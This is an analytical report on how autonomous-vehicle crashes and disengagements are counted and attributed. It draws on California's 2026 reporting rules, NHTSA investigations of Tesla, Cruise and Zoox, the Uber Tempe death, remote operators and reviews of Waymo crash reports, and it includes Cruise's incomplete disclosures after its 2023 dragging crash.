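Under the rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, a takeover in testing now counts only if the safety driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. A malfunction that only degrades the system's driving also qualifies.

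Several other measures accompany it. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), what a company must submit depends on its permit:

| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after system failures | Monthly | No report | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No report |
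| Immobilisations | No report | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

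California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains why the department changed its disengagement reporting rule. During the public comments, the industry had opposed expanding disengagement reporting, arguing that other measures were more directly related to safety and that companies would have to report large numbers of routine events. The department agreed. It said that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, whereas the new rule would capture real performance problems.

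The old rule covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safe operation, so this description of it is wrong. The DMV once explained that it chose the rule's wording to keep routine disengagements out. The description better fits what companies did. Khan and colleagues found that drivers often disengaged as a precaution in 2022 and 2023, and companies included those events in their reports.

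The new rule removes many of these precautionary takeovers from the reports, but companies still have to make a judgement. Instead of deciding whether safety required a takeover, they must now decide whether the system malfunctioned, which is a judgement about cause. The old rule plainly covered a case where a car fails to predict that a cyclist will turn and the safety driver brakes just in time. Under the new rule, a company could argue that every component worked as designed, so there was no malfunction. Another company might report the same event as degraded driving, which the definition also seems to allow.

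Which disengagements a company counts depends heavily on how it interprets "malfunction". In the federal data for 2022 and 2023, hardware and software trouble made up only 17% of the classified disengagements. A company that took "malfunction" to mean only this kind of trouble would leave out most of the errors of prediction, planning and perception. Similarly, in another analysis that Khan and colleagues review, of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, 69% were attributed to insufficiencies, where the system worked but was not good enough for the situation, and only 14% to faults.

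The narrow reading would probably keep most of the 272 technology failures in Google's first report and drop many of the 69 driver takeovers, possibly including some of the 13 that prevented a contact. It would also drop takeovers prompted by reckless road users. The old rule kept an event in a company's total even if the company blamed another driver, but under the new rule that explanation can keep the event out of the takeover count.

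Hard-braking reports may capture some of what this leaves out. A hard stop counts whatever its cause, so companies can report it without judging who was responsible. The department originally wanted companies to describe all the factors behind each stop and what they had done about them. It dropped the requirement after companies objected that this would take a lot of manual work, noting that it can still request information about particular incidents. The reports will therefore show how often a test fleet brakes hard, but not whether the braking was necessary. They also omit slower streets and commercial service, where unnecessary braking could lead to the minor rear-end crashes that the federal order no longer requires companies to report. California has aligned its crash reporting with the June 2025 version of that order, so its crash data are unlikely to fill the gap.

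The new rules do improve the mileage data used to calculate rates, because companies must now report miles driven in commercial service as well as in testing. NHTSA declined to require this reporting nationally.

The rules also add a source of judgement outside the companies. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

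## Incidents attributed to supervising drivers and remote operators

When a safety driver takes over in time, the result is a disengagement. If the driver takes over too late to prevent a crash, a record that shows only who was driving at impact will list it as a human crash. The same thing happens if the system gives up control just before the collision. This requires no misreporting, because a human was driving, if only for a fraction of a second.

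### Control at impact

The usual remedy is to count a crash against the system if automation was on at any point in a set window before impact. Counting only crashes where automation was still on at impact amounts to a window of zero. Tesla uses 5 seconds in its published safety figures, and NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its reporting order.

Suppose a test car is heading for a stopped truck that comes into view 8 seconds before impact. The safety driver is looking at a phone and never brakes. The answer depends on when the system hands over:

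| Automation ends | 0-second window | 5-second window | 30-second window | Time the driver had control with the truck in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds before impact | Human | System | System | 0.8 seconds |
| 3 seconds before | Human | System | System | 3 seconds |
| 12 seconds before | Human | Human | System | 8 seconds |
| 40 seconds before | Human | Human | Human | 8 seconds |

Some rules count a crash against the system if it was engaged within a set window before impact. No choice of window can settle responsibility, because the window measures when control changed, not what the driver or the system could have done while in control. A driver who takes over 0.8 seconds before impact can do almost nothing, yet a zero-second window attributes the crash to the driver. If the handover comes 12 seconds before impact, there is a fair case for blaming the driver, but a 30-second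 window still counts the crash against the system.

A long window also counts crashes that happened to follow a routine takeover, though usually not many. At 30 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. If a driver takes over once every 10 miles, and human driving is about as risky per mile as the system's, the window adds roughly 2.5% to the system's crash count. If the driver takes over every mile, it adds about 25%. A 30-second window therefore works better for systems that rarely hand over control than for those that do so often.

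A crash in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021 shows the effect of a zero-second window when there is no human to take over. The self-driving company Pony.ai had been testing cars in the state with no safety driver aboard, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Pony.ai wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) that a harmless rounding error had caused a diagnostic check to wrongly indicate that the car's location was incorrect. The check shut down the driving system while the car was moving. Less than 2.5 seconds later, in the company's words, "the vehicle's momentum caused it to collide" with a street sign on the median.

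The system was off at impact and no human was driving, so a zero-second window attributes this crash to nobody. A 5-second window attributes it to the system, which is right because the shutdown was the failure. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit. In February 2022, NHTSA told the company that it believed the software had a safety defect, which led to the first recall of an automated driving system.

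A safety driver aboard the car would have had under 2.5 seconds to notice the shutdown and steer away from the median. A report could then have truthfully described the same fault as a driver's failure to keep the car on the road.

### Tesla's Autopilot and inattentive drivers

NHTSA's longest inquiry into this problem concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The agency opened it in August 2021, after Teslas with Autopilot on had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) reviewed 16 such crashes and found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before impact.

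This figure would result if Autopilot detected obstacles too late and disengaged, or if drivers grabbed the wheel at the last moment, so it doesn't show that Autopilot was designed to shift blame. Under Tesla's own 5-second window, most or all of these crashes would still have counted as Autopilot crashes.

Most of the evidence about these crashes seems to count against the drivers. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

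The agency found the same pattern on a larger scale in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), written when it closed the investigation. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the information was too thin, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view:

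| Hazard in view before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

In a related set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. A coder reviewing these files one at a time could reasonably record "inattentive driver" for most of them.

NHTSA nevertheless concluded that Autopilot had a safety defect. The drivers had passed Tesla's own test of attention, but it relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel, so they could pass without watching the road. In the 11 emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, every driver had hands on the wheel before impact, and 9 had received no alert until the last minute. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and judged Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks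 on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. The agency had argued in 2022 that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. Tesla recalled the system in December 2023.

"Driver inattention" can therefore accurately describe every crash in a series without identifying what the crashes have in common. NHTSA could see the pattern because it examined hundreds of crashes together and compared the system with those of other makers.

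NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the steering assistance by accident. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and a driver who pushed hard enough cancelled the automatic steering while the car went on controlling its own speed. The car then drifted out of its lane. Other makers' systems paused the steering assistance in this situation and resumed it on their own. In 43 of the 55 cases, the crash came less than 5 seconds after the override. A 5-second window would apparently exclude the other 12, unless the analyst treats a car that still controls its own speed as automated. NHTSA named the combination of the driver's override and a design that made it easy to do unknowingly as the key contributor.

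### The Uber crash of 2018

A fully investigated death in Tempe, Arizona, shows the same division of responsibility. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's final report of 2019, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

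The safety driver had spent much of the trip looking at a phone. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the system. Under a zero-second window, which attributes a crash to the system only if it is engaged at impact, this crash would count as manual driving.

The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing safety drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that nearly always works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked footage from the cameras pointed at its drivers. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

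The criminal case had a narrower result. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A database built from convictions would name only her, and so would one that copied only the first line of the NTSB's finding. Both entries would be accurate, but another company couldn't learn from either that it should keep two people in the car or check the footage.

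### Remote operators

When a Tesla robotaxi gets stuck, staff can drive it remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while remote operators were driving. In July 2025, an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a third was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

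Tesla entered "Remote" in the field for operator type only for the Houston crash. In the two earlier cases, the public could not learn that a person had been driving until May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts five such crashes among the 43 that Tesla had reported for its robotaxis by November. Tesla's reports on all five listed the automated system as "verified engaged". That entry may be correct under NHTSA's 30-second rule, but anyone who reads only the fixed fields would probably assume that the software was driving.

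Excluding the five crashes would lower Tesla's total by 12%. That may be reasonable if the purpose is to judge how well the software drives. But Motorhead found that in at least four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over, so the software had already failed in a milder way. If a company excludes such crashes, its software's record will look better the more often the software gives up in difficult places and a person has to take over. The remote operators will look like bad drivers, partly because they get only the hard cases.

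Electrek notes that Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for them. The site also remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but this is true by definition and does not show how risky remote driving is.

Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving and that its staff only give advice, which the car can reject. Motorhead found no account of a remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Comparing companies by the operator field is still risky because Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, coded driverless operation differently in the federal data. An analyst who filters on a single value can miss all of one company's driverless crashes.

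Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

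A Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer overrode the automated system's correct decision to stop. The system was in control throughout, so a rule based on control counts the violation against the system. A rule based on who made the mistake would probably count it against the assistant. Two days after the NTSB published its account, the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* ran the headline "NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing" (2026), but the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. It has not yet established, for example, what the assistant could see or why one wrong answer was enough to override the decision to stop.

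Human error also can't explain the earlier violations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars running one software release sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way. The company knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, about two months before the Austin car passed the bus.

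Whether the software or a remote assistant caused an incident hardly matters to a parent or a city official, because Waymo supplies both. A figure for the service's safety should include incidents from both causes. Engineers need separate counts, because retraining staff won't fix the software.

California's new immobilisation reports will do little to separate them. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the reports cover only cases in which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They leave out events in which a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again, whether the advice was good or bad.

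### Do people blame the human too readily?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

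*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people judge this way. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian, so only the second had erred. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both had erred. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility.

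When only one driver had erred, that driver got most of the blame, with no significant difference between humans and machines. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less. A human main driver got about 17 more points of blame than a machine main driver in the first study (786 people) and 13 more in the second (382 people).

Splitting the blame between two drivers would not explain this. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, although it behaved identically in both cases. In the second, a machine scored about 76 when driving alone and 60 when a human supervised it. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't seem to be the reason either.

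The effect disappeared in a third study with 586 people, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The participants read short invented stories. Police officers, insurers and company engineers, who produce most incident records, have more information and different incentives, so they may judge differently. Awad and colleagues worry mainly that juries might be too lenient with makers of flawed systems.

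*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reviews newer research and reports mixed findings. Zhai and colleagues found that people hold the human less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. This fits the high score for the machine driving alone. But in other studies, people still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

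Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a crash of a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 named the crew as most responsible and 8 named the system or its manufacturer. For emergency driving, the numbers were 19 and 9. The sample is tiny, and a professional sense of duty may explain much of the result. Still, the staff accepted blame on behalf of their colleagues, even though the crew could probably have done little about most such crashes.

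### When it really is the human

Humans do cause some crashes, so a record that always blamed the system would also be misleading. In an earlier sample of 106 Autopilot crashes, NHTSA found that about a quarter seemed to result mainly from drivers using the system in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on ice. If a safety driver takes over from a car that was driving well and steers it into a post, attributing the crash to the software would give its engineers nothing to fix.

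A phrase such as "driver took control before impact" cannot separate these cases from the others. More useful evidence would include:

| Evidence | Points to the human | Points to the system or company |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a warning or handover and the crash | Enough for most drivers to react | Too short for most drivers |
| Checks on attention | The driver ignored or defeated them | The driver passed them without watching the road |
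| Other makers' systems | Similar crashes are about as common | Similar crashes are much rarer |
| Remote staff | One person erred with a clear view | Many err on the same prompt, or the view is poor |

The vehicle's logs can provide the timing and alerts, but the comparisons need data on many other trips, including those that ended safely. A company usually has this data for its own fleet, but a regulator has to request it and an outside researcher rarely sees it.

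If a company strengthens its checks on drivers and the same owners then crash less often, the old design probably contributed to the earlier crashes. If crashes don't become rarer, the result is harder to interpret, because the new checks may also be too weak. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Tesla's recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a similar inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026, because most of the known school-bus violations had happened after the software fix. If the cars in those later cases drove on without contacting a remote assistant, the fix was inadequate. If they contacted one and got wrong answers, NHTSA will need to find out how often assistants answer such prompts correctly before it can tell a careless employee from a badly designed job.

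## Crashes attributed to other road users

When a robotaxi crashes with no safety driver or remote operator involved, the person most likely to be blamed is another road user. That blame is often correct, but the crash can still expose a weakness in the automated driving system. The system may have contributed to the other person's mistake, for example by braking unnecessarily, or responded badly to the mistake and made the injuries worse.

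### Needless braking at Cruise and Zoox

The law usually blames the following driver for a rear-end crash, but whether the cars collide also depends on how hard the front car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a crash, that driver needs a gap of about 7 metres if the front car slows at half that rate, and about 20 metres if it slows at the same rate. A driver 12 metres back is following too closely but will crash only if the front car brakes at the higher rate.

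NHTSA has investigated two robotaxi companies over crashes like this. The first was Cruise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary from the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, lists three crashes with two injuries that Cruise had reported under the Standing General Order. In each, the Cruise car's software responded to a road user approaching quickly from behind by braking hard, which made a rear-end crash more likely, and the road user hit the back of the car.

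During the 20-month investigation, NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators, including 7,632 instances of hard braking by Cruise's software. It selected these by measures such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate, so the total is not a count of needless stops. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) concludes that Cruise's cars contributed to 10 crashes. Four of them injured people and involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

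The 10 crashes include the original three. NHTSA probably had reports of at least two of the other seven before it opened the case, judging by their report numbers. As with Autopilot, the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares several reports and asks why the front car braked.

Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024 because of unexpected braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes: the software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision at such short range, or the car could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. Cruise had already changed its perception, prediction and planning software, and it gave NHTSA data showing that hard braking had become rarer.

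Cruise (2024) disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said it was filing the recall to resolve the investigation. It argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Even if this is true, an average over all driving is a poor test for this defect, because the software tended to brake when someone was close behind, when a hard stop is most dangerous. Suppose a fleet brakes hard half as often as human drivers, but 1 in 20 of its hard stops happens with a vehicle too close behind to stop in time, compared with 1 in 100 for humans. The fleet would have these rear-end crashes two and a half times as often.

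The second company, Zoox, begins its recall chronology with two crashes four days apart in April 2024, both involving test cars with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another Zoox car and crossed from one side of the car's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

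NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on the Zoox case counts four collisions that the cars contributed to. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox did not have to report one of them under the Standing General Order, so NHTSA apparently learned of that collision only because the agency had asked Zoox for its hard-braking data.

| | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | December 2022 to August 2024 | May 2024 to March 2025 |
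| Crashes that prompted it | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes the cars contributed to, according to NHTSA | 10 | 4 |
| Of these, crashes with injuries | 4 | 3 |
| Vehicles recalled | 1,194 | 258 |

Zoox finished updating its cars in November 2024 and reported no further cases after the San Francisco crash. Like Cruise, it doubted that there was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight, but it recalled the software "in light of NHTSA's position". Rarity was a reasonable argument for the fleet it had then. A much larger fleet would meet fast-approaching motorcyclists every day, and the recall fixed the behaviour before that happened.

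The automated car was the struck vehicle in most, and perhaps all, of these 14 crashes. A statistic limited to crashes in which the car was legally at fault might have excluded all of them. NHTSA found the defects because it asked whether the cars had contributed to the crashes. In the IIHS coding of front-to-rear crashes, Teoh and colleagues similarly classified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in about 6% but as a definite or possible primary contributor in 13%.

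Both investigations began when NHTSA staff reviewed the companies' crash reports, a source that has been thinner since the 2025 amendment.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent studied the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what Cruise had told officials.

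Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's cameras and sensors. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds before | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal. She crosses the robotaxi's lane and pauses in the next one. |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. The robotaxi, in the lane beside it, is doing 17.6 mph. |
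| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. |
| 0.25 seconds before | The robotaxi starts to brake, from 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.8 seconds after | The robotaxi stops, then moves off again and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 seconds after | The system detects that one wheel is turning out of step with the others and orders an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 seconds after | The robotaxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

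The police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. Nobody seriously disputes that the Nissan caused the first impact.

Responsibility for the second impact is less clear. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. At night, drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to something unexpected, and braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A typical driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the two impacts. The margin is small, and a driver who saw the Nissan hit her and reacted in 1.7 seconds could have stopped in time.

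Exponent calculated that a brake command no later than 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian. That left the system about 2 seconds to act after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, which is more than a computer needs to react. Instead, the robotaxi sped up slightly because its planning software did not account for a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. Exponent called this lack of anticipation a contributing factor. It also wrote that the robotaxi's collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the first impact, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

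The engineer Philip Koopman argued in *Safety Analysis of Two Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Injuries* (2023) that the robotaxi had missed even earlier chances. It could have held back when the light turned green with someone in the crosswalk ahead. It could also have stopped when the Nissan was about to hit the pedestrian, because nobody can predict where a person will land after such a collision. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down as necessary.

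The system caused the dragging. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and remain stopped after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but to pull over to the edge of the road after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error led the software to treat that spot as unsuitable. One camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not identify them as a person's. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

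The car could have dragged the person farther. Cruise had programmed its cars to continue for up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to pull over. This one stopped after 20 feet because of the wheel fault, not because the system had recognised that someone was underneath.

### What Cruise told officials and reporters

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Within about 35 minutes of the crash, Cruise had made a 21-second video to correct them. It showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the robotaxi dragged them. At 12:16 am, the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". According to Quinn Emanuel, the team did not yet know this was wrong.

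At 3:45 am, the company's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian beneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6 am meeting attended by more than 100 people. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to change the public statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop.

At a meeting to prepare for that morning's NHTSA briefing, Cruise staff drafted an answer saying they had "not identified a fault in AV response". Notes from the meeting record that the company's deputy general counsel considered the movement the "biggest issue candidly". At the 10:30 am briefing, an employee tried to play the full video, but his internet connection kept failing. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the video at 1:40 pm.

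Less than an hour later, Cruise filed the crash report, which was then due within a day. Staff had edited the draft carefully, changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but the report did not mention the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the report said he had not known about the dragging. On 10 October, Cruise filed a second report with the same narrative and said there were no updates. Some employees thought the narrative only had to cover the collision, although the order called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, in November.

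Quinn Emanuel put much of the blame on the Cruise leadership's fixation on correcting the story that the robotaxi had caused the crash, and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. One executive wanted to begin meetings with regulators with a short clip of the Nissan's impact to "establish clear fault of human driver". Cruise was right about who had caused the first impact, but its account covered little else. Quinn Emanuel relied mainly on Cruise's documents and employees and did not interview the regulators, so its finding about intent is less well supported than its timeline.

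California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two weeks later, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on the pedestrian investigation, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and told NHTSA that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary". In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan for complying with the reporting order (Fortune, 2024).

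In the NHTSA consent order that imposed the penalty, Cruise said it had reviewed all its earlier crash reports and amended four to add necessary details about the system's role or performance. Researchers who used the original versions of those four would have had an incomplete account of what the system did.

California's crash records were even less complete. Cruise decided it did not have to file a state report on the 2 October crash because the car was operating under a deployment permit, not a testing permit. Koopman compared federal and state records of Cruise's driverless crashes in July and August 2023. Of the 39 crashes in the federal data, 31 were missing from the state's. Seven of those 31 involved a known or possible injury. One of the missing crashes, on 26 August, injured a pedestrian, which contradicts the statement in Quinn Emanuel's report that the October crash was the first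 pedestrian injury in over five million miles of Cruise's driving.

### Coding only the first harmful event

US crash databases commonly record a "first harmful event", the first event in a crash that causes injury or damage. Analysts use it to sort crashes into types, such as collisions with pedestrians or fixed objects. In the San Francisco crash, the first harmful event was the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, before the robotaxi touched her.

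| Phase | What happened | Main contributor | Captured by the first harmful event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impact | The Nissan hit the pedestrian | The Nissan's driver | Yes |
| Second impact | The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds later | The Nissan's driver, with some contribution from the system | No |
| Dragging | The robotaxi pulled over with her underneath | The automated driving system | No |

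The code is accurate and useful for studying how pedestrians get hit. A single field for the primary contributor would probably list the Nissan's driver as well. But the recall dealt with the third phase, and neither field would give an engineer or regulator a reason to look there. A single entry for the worst injury would not either, because it would not show how much of the harm the dragging caused.

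The software that decides what a robotaxi does after a collision runs only when one has happened, and most collisions involving robotaxis begin with someone else's mistake. Removing those crashes from a statistic therefore also removes most of the evidence about how the system behaves after a crash. In the IIHS sample, keeping only the crashes in which Waymo's car was a definite or possible primary contributor would discard 54 of the 64 crashes.

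Coding only the first event in a crash can also make an automated car look more harmful than it was. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The collision threw him into the path of another car, and he died. The first harmful event was his collision with the Waymo, although the other car may have done most of the harm.

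A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, two months later also had a second phase, but this time the problem was that the car stayed still. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) says a teenager opened the door of a Waymo and got out while it was moving at what the company said was 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car off. His foot was not broken.

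The teenager's decision to get out explains the first injury, and a coder could reasonably stop there, but it does not explain why he was trapped for eight minutes. The newsletter calls the car's failure to move a serious mistake and suggests that Waymo may have made its software more cautious about moving after the Cruise crash. But a car that cannot tell exactly where a trapped person is may injure them further by moving, and in San Francisco emergency crews had repeatedly told Cruise to keep the car still. The fairer criticism may be that nobody was able to free him sooner. To study that, a database would need to record how long he was trapped and when Waymo's staff learned of it.

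### Reading serious Waymo crashes one by one

Most serious crashes involving driverless cars are very different from these. *Understanding AI*, a newsletter run by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, has repeatedly reviewed the reports that Waymo files with NHTSA and sorted every driverless crash that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The first two of the three reviews below are its *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* and *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.

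| Period | Serious crashes | Waymo stationary or hit from behind | Waymo at fault, or fault mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to February 2025 | 38 | 24 | 4 |
| February to August 2025 | 45 | 31 | 5 |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | 78 | 60 | 4 |
| All three | 161 | 115 (71%) | 13 (8%) |

Some of the remaining crashes happened when another car ran a red light or turned across the Waymo's path, or when a passenger opened a door into a cyclist. Only two of the 161 crashes seemed clearly to be Waymo's fault. In one, its car knocked a plastic crate into the path of a scooter, and in the other, a wheel fell off its car.

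There is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely drive into people or vehicles. The latest review, which probably covers more than 100 million miles, includes only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have shared responsibility. That car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph. Waymo would also find it hard to misreport basic facts, such as whether its car was stopped at a red light, because the other driver, passengers and often the police were there.

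The reviews are less reliable on whether a car should have stopped. Usually one writer reads narratives that Waymo wrote, and Lee acknowledges that in most cases he has only Waymo's side of the story. Anyone who had read Cruise's first two reports this way would have blamed the San Francisco crash on the Nissan's driver and not learned about the dragging. There is no sign that Waymo has left out anything comparable, but this method could not detect such an omission.

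Of the 48 crashes in the latest review in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, 24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. These crashes are almost no evidence against the system. In another 23, the Waymo was moving, yielding to someone, or picking up or dropping off a passenger. Judging these requires knowing why the car slowed or stopped where it did, which the narratives don't always explain. In one case, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, but there may not have been one. In another, the car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for no stated reason. The review suggests that both cars may have braked needlessly, but its table still groups these crashes with those at red lights.

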